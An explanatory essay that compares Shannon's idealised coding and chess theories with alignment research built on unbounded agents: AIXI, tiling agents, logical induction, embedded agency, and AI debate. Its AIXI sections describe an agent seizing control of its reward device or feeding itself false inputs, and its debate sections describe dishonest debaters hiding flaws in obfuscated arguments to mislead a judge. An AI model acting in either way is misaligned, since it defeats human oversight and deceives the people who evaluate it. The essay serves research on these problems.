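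Engineers therefore had Shannon's limit before they had codes that approached it, unlike the builders of steam engines, who had no limit to aim at until Carnot. They knew how much improvement was still possible, so they could recognise a good code. The theorem also showed that long codewords were worth the trouble. It didn't show how to make a long code easy to decode, which took about half a century to work out.

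Shannon's limit also ignores delay, since a receiver can't finish decoding a long codeword until all of it has arrived. In 2010 Yury Polyanskiy, Vincent Poor and Sergio Verdú calculated what this costs, sharpening a result from the 1960s. For random errors like those in the 1,000-digit line, the best possible rate with codewords of n digits is approximately

R ≈ C − √(V/n) × Q⁻¹(ε) + (log₂ n)/2n

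Here C is the capacity per digit and ε is the acceptable chance of decoding a codeword wrongly. Q⁻¹(ε) comes from the normal distribution and is 3.09 when ε is one in a thousand. V measures how much the damage varies from one codeword to another, and is 0.435 for that line. With codewords of 100 digits, the maximum rate is about 750 bits a second instead of 919. It rises to about 860 with 1,000 digits and 900 with 10,000, but a codeword of 10,000 digits takes ten seconds to arrive. This is de-idealisation by varying a parameter, much like correcting the ideal gas law. The maximum rate also approaches capacity smoothly as codewords get longer, so an engineer can calculate how much a shorter codeword would lower it before designing the code.

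### Perfect chess

In the nineteenth century Johann Maelzel exhibited the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued in an 1836 essay that there must be a person inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that Babbage's machine could carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent's choices are unpredictable.

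Poe overlooked the possibility that a machine could have a fixed rule for choosing a reply to any position, even one it can't predict. Others saw this without Turing's theory. Babbage wrote in his memoirs in 1864 that an automaton could play any game of skill, and sketched a rule for looking ahead. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that could checkmate a lone king with a king and rook.

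Shannon's 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess described how a player with unlimited computing power could play perfectly. Rules about draws keep every game finite, so the player could list every possible game to its end and mark each final position as a win, draw or loss. The player then works backwards, giving each earlier position the value of the best move for whichever side is to move. When this reaches the current position, the best move is known. Alignment theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use Shannon's method as an example of solving a problem in principle before solving it in practice.

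Shannon also explained why nobody could do this. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black can be played in about 1,000 ways. A game of 40 moves on each side then has about 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, variations. A machine checking a million variations a second would need more than 10¹⁰⁶ years to choose the first move.

He therefore proposed looking only a few moves ahead and estimating how good the resulting positions are. His example evaluation function gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean evaluating about a billion positions, which would take about 17 minutes at a million positions per second. Shannon thought a program that examined every move would be slow and weak, and suggested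 following only the most forceful lines until the position became quiet.

### From Shannon's paper to Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997, 47 years after that paper. Poe had thought that once someone discovered how to make a machine play chess, it would be easy to extend the same principle to make it win every game, so he took the Turk's occasional defeats as evidence that it was a fake.

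One of the most important improvements came directly from the exhaustive solution. Suppose White has found a move that guarantees a draw and is now considering another. If Black has a winning reply, White can reject the move without looking at Black's other replies. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and it chooses a move as good as the full search would. With 30 moves in each position, looking six single moves ahead means evaluating 729 million final positions. Pruning reduces this to 54,000 if the best moves are examined first. A program can therefore look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

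The exhaustive solution did not help design the evaluation function, because a player who can search to the end of the game never has to judge an unfinished position. Shannon had to take his point values from chess players' experience. Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 features, which its designers adjusted with help from grandmasters. They also designed special chips, and 480 of them together examined up to 200 million positions a second. That is up to 36 billion positions in three minutes, a negligible share of 10¹²⁰. Programmers also had to invent ways for programs to store positions already searched and to follow checks and captures further than quiet moves.

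Shannon's preference for selective search was only partly right. In the 1970s, programmers found that as computers got faster, programs that examined every move to a fixed depth often beat programs that tried to choose the promising ones. Deep Blue combined the two approaches by searching nearly every move at first and then searching forcing lines more deeply.

People have since run something close to the ideal solution on small enough problems. Programmers have computed perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces by working backwards from checkmate. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play in draughts (checkers) leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but pruning and tables of endings meant they had to examine only a small fraction.

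### Why the ideal model fitted so well

The rules of chess describe the game completely, whereas the rocket equation leaves out the flame inside the engine. A program that applies the rules correctly is searching the real game, and it falls short of perfect play mainly because it stops early. A code is also a mathematical object, and the receiver decodes exactly the code that the designer wrote down. Since Shannon had mostly left out the computing required, faster computers closed much of the gap between ideal and practice in both cases, and they made Gallager's codes practical more than thirty years after he invented them.

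The voltages in a computer vary continuously, but engineers design the circuits to treat any voltage in one range as 0 and any voltage in another as 1, with a gap between the two. This makes the hardware match the mathematics closely enough that a programmer can usually ignore the voltages, whereas engineers could not make the burning spray in a rocket engine match a simplified model that closely.

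Shannon's formula for the telephone line assumes noise that is equally strong at every frequency and fluctuates at random, but engineers can't choose the noise they face. The noise in a radio signal from a distant spacecraft is very close to this ideal, but telephone lines also have clicks and echoes. A scratch on a compact disc is further from the ideal, because it can destroy thousands of neighbouring digits and leave the rest untouched. A code designed for scattered errors would fail on such a scratch, so the disc's designers spread the digits of each codeword along the track. A scratch then damages only a few digits in any one codeword, and the code can correct them.

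## AI alignment with unlimited computing power

Shannon could specify a program for perfect chess in 1950, although no computer could finish running it. Alignment theorists call such a program an unbounded solution, meaning that it is fully specified and would solve the problem with unlimited computing power. In 2015 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, explained that MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Usually that meant imagining an enormous computer and a very simple goal. Of the problems it still could not solve, MIRI kept those that mathematicians could start on at once, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to an AI.

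Any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one, so somebody who can't write an aligned AI for an unlimited computer can't write one for a real computer either. But the unlimited computer may not be the best place to start. The Wright brothers found good wing shapes by testing them, and engineers can find a working program the same way.

Soares thought trial and error would not be enough for a system more intelligent than its makers. His example was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design an oscillator on a circuit board. One resulting circuit did not use the board's capacitors. Instead, it used the board's tracks as a radio receiver, which picked up an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed this possibility.

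### A computer the size of Jupiter

In Soares's main example, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories and laboratories, and has to write a program that makes the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The programmer can ignore what the program might take apart to get the carbon, because the exercise is about whether a program can pursue even this goal. The program has to build a model of the world, predict what would happen under different plans, and choose the plan whose predicted result contains the most diamond.

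In 2015 nobody knew how to write such a program, even for that computer. But researchers did know a brute-force method for getting as much reward as possible from an unknown environment, which sounds like a similar problem.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined two existing theories in 2000. Decision theory covers how to act when the probabilities are known. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, supplies probabilities when they are not known, by treating every computer program as a hypothesis and giving shorter programs more weight. The result is an imaginary agent called AIXI. In each cycle k, from 1 to m, it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives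 this rule for choosing the next action (the brackets after "max" and Σ show what each one ranges over):

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be running the environment, and U is a universal machine like Turing's, which runs q on the agent's actions. A program counts only if it would have produced every observation and reward so far. Its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end. The alternating sums and maxima work much like Shannon's exhaustive chess. AIXI averages over everything the environment might do next, assumes that it will then choose its best action, and repeats this up to cycle m.

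Suppose that only two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and that one cycle remains. The shorter program has four times the weight, so its probability is 80 per cent. It predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right. The longer program predicts a reward of 0 for the left and 3 for the right. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left button and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses the left. If the longer program had 11 bits, the expected rewards would be 0.67 and 1, and AIXI would press the right.

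AIXI's main drawback, which Hutter named in his first abstract, is that it is uncomputable. To apply the rule exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs ever produce the required output, and Turing's work implies that no machine can do this in general. A variant called AIXItl uses only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It is computable, but each cycle takes about t × 2^l steps, and 2^l is about 10³⁰¹ when l = 1,000.

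AIXI nonetheless gave a complete specification of an agent that learns to get reward in any computable environment. Researchers had mostly discussed such agents informally. Shane Legg, a former student of Hutter's, co-founded Google DeepMind, and MIRI reports that its founders counted his thesis among four signs that it was time to start practical work on general AI.

It is less clear how much the theory helped with that work. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published an approximation that used a much simpler class of models and sampled possible plans instead of trying them all. It learned tic-tac-toe, a small form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without knowing the rules in advance. Hutter wrote that it would be sensational if a single algorithm could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and he thought a variant of this program might do it. Legg co-authored DeepMind's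 2015 paper on an algorithm that learned 49 Atari games. But that algorithm combined a neural network with Q-learning, a method from 1989, and did not search through programs or weight them by length.

A weakness in the ideal itself emerged the same year. The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it, much as the length of a sentence depends on the language. This matters little for prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by no more than a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. They constructed a weighting that favours the hypothesis that the environment will behave normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, but will never give any reward again if the agent deviates. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost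 no reward from it. Since it never deviates, it never finds out that deviating would not have ended the reward.

Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not set AIXI apart. AIXI's behaviour also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal Turing machine, whereas the efficiency of Carnot's ideal engine does not depend on which gas it uses.

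### What the formula exposed

Because AIXI is fully specified, alignment researchers could use it to show exactly how an intelligent agent might go wrong. The formula scores plans only by the numbers that arrive as rₖ. If people reward AIXI for making diamonds, and it finds a plan for gaining lasting control of the device that sends the reward, the formula ranks that plan above making diamonds. *Delusion Box*, an online article, credits an early version of this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent replace its own inputs. A reward-maximising agent will use it, whatever happens to the rest of the world.

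In 2012 Hutter thought AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because it would then die and lose its long-term reward. That argument fails if the agent can take over the reward and also protect itself. In 2022 he co-wrote *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which argues that the danger is real because an agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people. No observation can refute this, because people sent the reward every time they were satisfied.

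AIXI's other fault is that it treats itself as outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. In the formula, the actions enter q from outside, and the maxima are calculated as if the agent will keep choosing the best action until cycle m. Nothing in the environment can damage the machine that does the choosing, whereas a real robot could drop an anvil on its own computer. AIXI also can't include itself among its hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI is not.

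### Where the diamond machine gets stuck

The programmer with the Jupiter-sized computer could use AIXI's hypotheses to predict observations, but not to count diamonds. Each hypothesis is a program that turns actions into observations and rewards, and AIXI needs only the output. A diamond maker has to find where the program represents carbon atoms and the bonds between them. The program can be any string of bits that gives the right output, and nobody has a general procedure for finding those representations in it. MIRI places the failure in the first step, building the model, because brute force produces models that can't be inspected in the later steps.

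Rewarding the machine for each diamond would avoid this step but would bring back the problem of an agent seizing its reward. Soares noted that brute force works for a task like recognising pictures only if the pictures and scores come from an indestructible box. If the agent can break the box open, the highest-scoring plan is probably to do that and alter the score.

The goal also has to keep its meaning when the machine revises its model of physics. The machine might begin by treating atoms as basic objects, then discover protons, neutrons and electrons, and later quantum fields. Its concept of a covalent bond has to refer to the same thing throughout.

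Some readers of MIRI's post suspected that the assumption of unlimited computing had created this difficulty. One argued that only a machine with unlimited computing would replace all its models with a single, most detailed one. A real machine would have to switch between coarse and detailed models and would need links between them to work at all, so ordinary AI research might supply those links. In reply to a similar complaint, Soares said that one can always leave spare computing power unused. He also mentioned the expert systems of the 1970s, which relied on collections of ad hoc rules until Judea Pearl and others developed a general way to reason about uncertainty with probabilities.

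Later work on neural networks partly supports the readers. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that corresponded to things such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and changed the model's answers by strengthening those patterns. Nobody had designed the model to be inspected this way. But recognising one bridge is much easier than counting diamonds reliably in a model that is still changing.

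### Trusting a successor

MIRI's researchers also studied agents that design better versions of themselves and aim to preserve their goals in the new versions. They called these tiling agents, because each one repeats its pattern in the next, like tiles on a floor. In the fiction that compares alignment with rocketry, Newton's cannonball stands for the problem of preserving these goals.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed a simple case in 2013. An agent takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action serves its goal. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't go through the successor's actions in advance, since an agent that could do so would hardly need a successor. It has to argue in general terms:

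1. The successor will act only if it has a proof in T that the action serves the goal.
2. If T proves that an action serves the goal, the action does serve the goal.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will serve the goal.

The agent can't prove step 2, even though it looks harmless. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", it can already prove S. The agent could therefore prove step 2 for a particular action only if it could already prove that the action served the goal. If T could prove the step for every statement, it could also prove false ones such as 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

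The agent can get round this by using a stronger system than its successor. If it reasons in T plus an axiom that proofs in T are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. That successor can approve only agents with a weaker system than its own. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms, each stating that the system below it is reliable, can have about a hundred generations of successors before the axioms run out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found constructions that avoid this decline, but MIRI's researchers regarded them as only partial solutions.

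### Probabilities for mathematics

An agent that acted on probabilities would not need proof. But standard probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about mathematics, because it gives every theorem a probability of 1, including theorems nobody has proved yet. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published an algorithm called a logical inductor, which gives mathematical statements reasonable probabilities before it can prove or disprove them.

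The algorithm treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 10 per cent. The traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. Each day the algorithm adds more traders, limits what each can lose, and calculates prices at which their combined trades can make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

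Many other properties follow, because a trader could exploit any lasting mistake. For instance, if no fast program can find a pattern in the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 0.1 for digits too far along to calculate. A logical inductor also has a limited form of self-trust. Assuming that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 90 per cent now. This resembles step 2 of the successor argument, but Löb's theorem does not rule it out, because this kind of self-trust concerns probabilities rather than proof.

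Logical induction is probably the strongest result of MIRI's method. It solved a problem that previously had no known solution even with unlimited computing power. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no practical limit on how long that is. It also covers only how to form beliefs, not how to choose actions.

### Agents inside the world

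In 2018 Abram Demski and Garrabrant gathered many of the remaining problems under the name embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. An embedded agent is smaller than the world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. The agent's parts might develop aims of their own, and it may have to rely on successors more intelligent than itself.

An agent that reasons about itself can get even an easy decision wrong. Suppose a robot that knows its own program has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for a proof of a statement such as "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", and then takes whichever note gives more money according to the statement. If it found a proof of that statement, it would take the $5. The part about the $10 would then be true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false.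 So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the robot's formal system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement itself, and the robot may really take the $5.

The best result on fitting an agent inside its own hypotheses is probably the reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described in 2015. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will output, even if the program consults the device. When a fixed answer would cause a contradiction, the device answers at random. A version of AIXI with access to this device can include itself, and other agents like it, among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think researchers may have underrated the idea, partly because a program can approximate one such device more and more closely. The agent still needs unlimited computing power, so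 the theory gives little idea of how the agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

### How unbounded analysis can mislead

MIRI's researchers described several ways their own method could fail. One is that a theorist may simplify away the confusing part of the problem. With tiling agents, for example, one could give the first agent enough computing power to simulate its successor exactly and check everything it does. But this works only because the first agent is now larger than the successor, and the aim was to understand agents that build something more capable than themselves. The researchers' remedy was to add what had been left out as a new requirement, in this case that the agent must approve a successor without knowing exactly what it will do.

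A theorist may also hide the confusion in an undefined term. To deal with the anvil, they could add a quantity X to AIXI's formula for the value of everything that happens to the agent's own hardware. Nobody knows how to calculate X, so the formula would no longer describe a program, even one for an unlimited computer. The researchers thought a paper that had been very easy to write was one warning sign of both mistakes.

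Nobody can run an unbounded program, so mistakes that a test would reveal may survive. A programmer whose rule for chess is "choose the move with the greatest ideal goodness" discovers that this isn't a rule when trying to write the code for ideal goodness. MIRI's researchers thought an experienced theorist could notice such a mistake at a whiteboard. The history of AIXI suggests that this can be slow, since fifteen years passed between Hutter's first paper on AIXI and the proof that a bad choice of weights could leave it doing nothing, although this flaw was also found through mathematics.

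### Will real AI systems resemble these agents?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objected to modeling advanced AI as a single rational agent. He argued that people develop AI to perform particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a chip, with limited time and resources. In his view, a large collection of such services could do everything a superintelligent agent could do without pursuing any goal of its own. The collection need not behave like a rational agent, even if each service does. If Drexler is right, theorems about agents that pass on their goals may be correct and still have little to do with the AI that people build.

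One reply is that developers will not stop at services. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that act for themselves will outcompete those that only give advice, because they work faster and can learn from what they do. Events have supported part of this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of making an agent from a language model, in which developers train a network to predict text and then train it further with rewards. Such a system acts, but it doesn't necessarily maximise anything consistently, so this answers only half of Drexler's objection.

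MIRI hoped that a theory of agents would be useful whatever design the first powerful AI systems had, even if no one ever built an ideal agent. MIRI compared such a theory to probability theory, which programmers use in programs that are far from perfect reasoners. But the comparison also counts against theory-first work, because insurers were calculating with probabilities more than a century before Andrey Kolmogorov gave the subject its modern foundations in 1933.

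### What became of MIRI's programme

MIRI moved away from the method in stages. In 2017 it began a new line of research that involved more programming, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new results private. In a December 2020 strategy update, it reported that the newer line had largely failed, meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. That assessment did not cover logical induction or embedded agency, which other MIRI researchers were still pursuing. But in April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was plainly not going to solve the alignment problem.

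In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, and try to get governments to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than humans. It would still support some alignment research, but doubted that the research would succeed in time without a halt. In June it parted ways with its agent-foundations team. Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the call for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

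None of this shows that the theorems were wrong or the problems badly chosen. MIRI had only three researchers when Soares described the method, and its leaders changed course largely because they expected powerful AI to arrive before the theory was ready. But the method had not produced anything they would have trusted to make such a system safe. Engineers took nearly half a century to find practical codes close to Shannon's limit, and telephone companies could keep using worse codes in the meantime.

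### Ideal predictors and trained networks

Researchers elsewhere, including at Google, have continued the work. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world, which is to let it predict its own actions with the same programs it uses to predict everything else. Others had generally assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter considered an environment that repeats each of the agent's actions back to it. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident of this rule. But after a standard correction that makes its probabilities add up to 1, it learns every deterministic computable environment. The failure is a worst case in which an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself.

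Meulemans and colleagues, a mostly Google group that includes Hutter, developed a fuller theory of agents that predict their own actions. These agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Standard game theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy of oneself, but the new agent cooperates because it expects the copy to choose as it does. Meulemans and colleagues proved that their agents approach a new kind of equilibrium if their hypotheses include the true description of their world, and used reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition. They suggest the theory as an ideal model for language-model agents, which also predict actions and observations together, but the theory's universal agents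 need unlimited computing power.

Solomonoff's predictor, the predictive part of the ideal, considers every program, so nobody can run it. But a programmer can generate data with random programs and train a network to predict the output. Bloem (2025) tested this approach in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, using small neural networks with random weights as the programs. He fed random characters through one network, fed some of the output through others, and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on about 20 million of the resulting sequences. Each sequence was 512 characters long, and none came from real text.

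He then measured how well the transformer predicted characters in material it had not been trained on. Random guessing has a loss of 8 bits per character, because there are 256 possible characters. As a stronger baseline, he used a simple statistical model that predicts each character from up to five preceding ones, by counting what followed them earlier in the same passage. The transformer beat random guessing on every dataset. On Wikipedia, a German book and computer code, it also clearly beat the simple model, and larger transformers did better.

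On most of the artificial datasets, however, the simple model did as well or better. In one of these datasets, every six random bits were followed by the same six in reverse. An ideal predictor would get the second six right every time, but Bloem's transformer did not solve the task. He calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement for his method.

Bloem also trained the network further on Wikipedia or the source code of Linux. It reached about the same accuracy as a network that started from scratch, but with about a million fewer sequences. That count excludes the 20 million random sequences, so the method reduces total training only if people reuse the network for many tasks. The experiment supports the idea that a network can learn general patterns from random computation. The network took no actions and pursued no reward, so the experiment could not test whether a trained system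 would share AIXI's faults.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, considers an agent that acts on an imperfect copy of the ideal predictor. The total prediction error (the sum of squared errors in its probabilities) is at most

2 ln 2 × (log₂(1/w) + κη/w)

Here w is the ideal predictor's initial weight on the true environment, η is the copy's average shortfall from the ideal during training, measured in bits, and κ is the largest factor by which the agent's choices make a situation more common than it was in training. The first term in the brackets comes from not knowing the environment, and it applies even to the ideal predictor. For w = 1/1,000 it is about 10. If η is only 0.01 and κ is 10, the second term is 100. Suwandi proved that the penalty does grow in this way for infinitely many environments, so no better proof could remove it in general. Planning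 can make κ large, because a planner tends to choose actions whose results the predictor overrates.

This is a de-idealisation, like the formula for short codewords in Shannon's theory. It is harder to use because nobody knows what weight an ideal predictor would give the real world, whereas an engineer knows the length of a codeword. Nobody has shown that any language model meets Suwandi's condition on η, either.

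Suwandi also applies the theory to Golden Handcuffs, a 2026 design by Ebtekar and Cohen for an agent that hands control to a mentor when it expects poor results. An error in the predictor can change when the agent hands over control. Suwandi calculates how cautious the threshold must be for the agent to hand over whenever the ideal agent would. But even an agent that hands over at the same moments as the ideal agent may fail to prevent bad events that the ideal agent avoids.

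## AI debate: theorems about perfect debaters, experiments with real ones

AI debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers people can't judge directly. Two systems argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI, and training rewards the one the judge prefers. Like MIRI's work on ideal agents, the proposal began with theory that assumed unlimited computing power, but researchers could soon test it with people and later with language models.

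*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge picks a winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point but can weigh both. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues said only experiments could settle.

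### What a limited judge can settle

To study the game mathematically, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge may be unable to solve a huge sudoku but can check a completed grid, so a single adviser, honest or not, is enough for puzzles of that kind. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes the question of who wins from a given position in a board game, if the rules limit the number of moves.

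The proof is short because mathematicians already knew that every question in PSPACE can be restated as whether the first player in a game can win no matter how the second player replies. The players take turns, and a quick check at the end decides who won. In the debate, Alice is the first player, Bob is the second, and the judge runs the check.

Counting primes shows how a debate can shrink a large question. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

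1. Alice has to say how many are in each half. She gives 4 for 1–8, which is right, and 3 for 9–16, which is one too many. Bob challenges 9–16.
2. She gives 1 for 9–12 and 2 for 13–16. Bob challenges 13–16, where the only prime is 13.
3. She gives 1 for 13–14 and 1 for 15–16. Bob challenges 15–16.
4. She claims that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob challenges 15, the judge finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

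The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether one number is prime. If her total is false, at least one of the parts must be false too, so Bob always has something to challenge. If she tells the truth, he has no winning challenge. A debate over how many primes there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) takes 1,000 rounds.

The theorem relies on three idealisations:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power. In that larger debate, Bob has to know at the start how many primes there are in a range of some 10³⁰⁰ numbers.
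- The judge never makes a mistake.
- Both debaters play a zero-sum game perfectly, so training must have found their best strategies.

Irving and colleagues called the complexity results "analogies only", and worried that human judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear. Their one formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. An honest program and a lying one took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time when given six random pixels, while the honest program won 88.9 per cent of the debates. The debaters could consult the judge while searching for their best moves, so they played close to perfectly, and neither could lie about a pixel.

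### A flaw that neither side can find

Language models could not yet debate well, so the next experiments used people. Debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters used evasion and ambiguity, and that new rules dealt with both. For instance, when a debater seemed to change the meaning of an earlier statement, the opponent could question one of that debater's teammates who had seen the debate only up to that statement.

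They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that a long argument is wrong somewhere but neither can say where. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks another claim, A, that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these statements is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater then supports each statement with two more, built in a similar way, so there is one false statement among four, then one among eight. After ten rounds there is one among 1,024, and the honest debater doesn't know which to challenge.

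A dishonest debater can make a long argument in which any single statement the judge checks will almost certainly be true. Barnes and Christiano found they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and could not distinguish them from honest ones. The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step.

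The problem doesn't appear in the theorem because the theorem assumes that Bob can find any flaw. A quick test can show that a 617-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and say that no range contains a factor. As in the prime-counting game, Bob has to challenge a range where the claim is false. With unlimited computing power he could find one by factoring the number, but a real Bob can't, even though he knows that the factors exist. Faster computers helped chess programs get closer to perfect play, but they wouldn't solve this problem, because the dishonest debater could choose a longer number.

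Irving and others had pointed out that perfect play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that an AI's own compact concepts would make up for its limited computing power. The experiments showed that ordinary debaters could create the difficulty deliberately, in plain language. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters had enough computing power to verify, a much smaller class than PSPACE.

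### Debaters with limited computing power

Theorists responded by dropping the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side has unlimited power. One debater writes out all its reasoning in steps a careful person could check, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge looks only at that part. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the reasoning is, and the theory allows for judgments that vary at random.

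Bob can now find the flaw because he can read every step, but Alice has to write them all. For a program, this would mean documenting how and why each piece of the code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument people could check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into parts but gives Bob a different job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues from there until a human judges the last subclaim.

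Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 0.1 probability of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she splits that subclaim the same way, it is off by only 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little, and Bob can win without finding the flaw.

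This method requires Alice's honest arguments to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 do, Bob has to overturn 17 of them to reverse the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 do, overturning any one is enough, so ρ is 50. Bob could defeat this second argument, even if it were correct, by raising a slight doubt about every study.

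The protocol rejects fragile arguments whether they are true or false, so instability makes it less useful but not less safe. An honest Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim. The theorem's bound on Bob's computing contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so the guarantee suits only small splits. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

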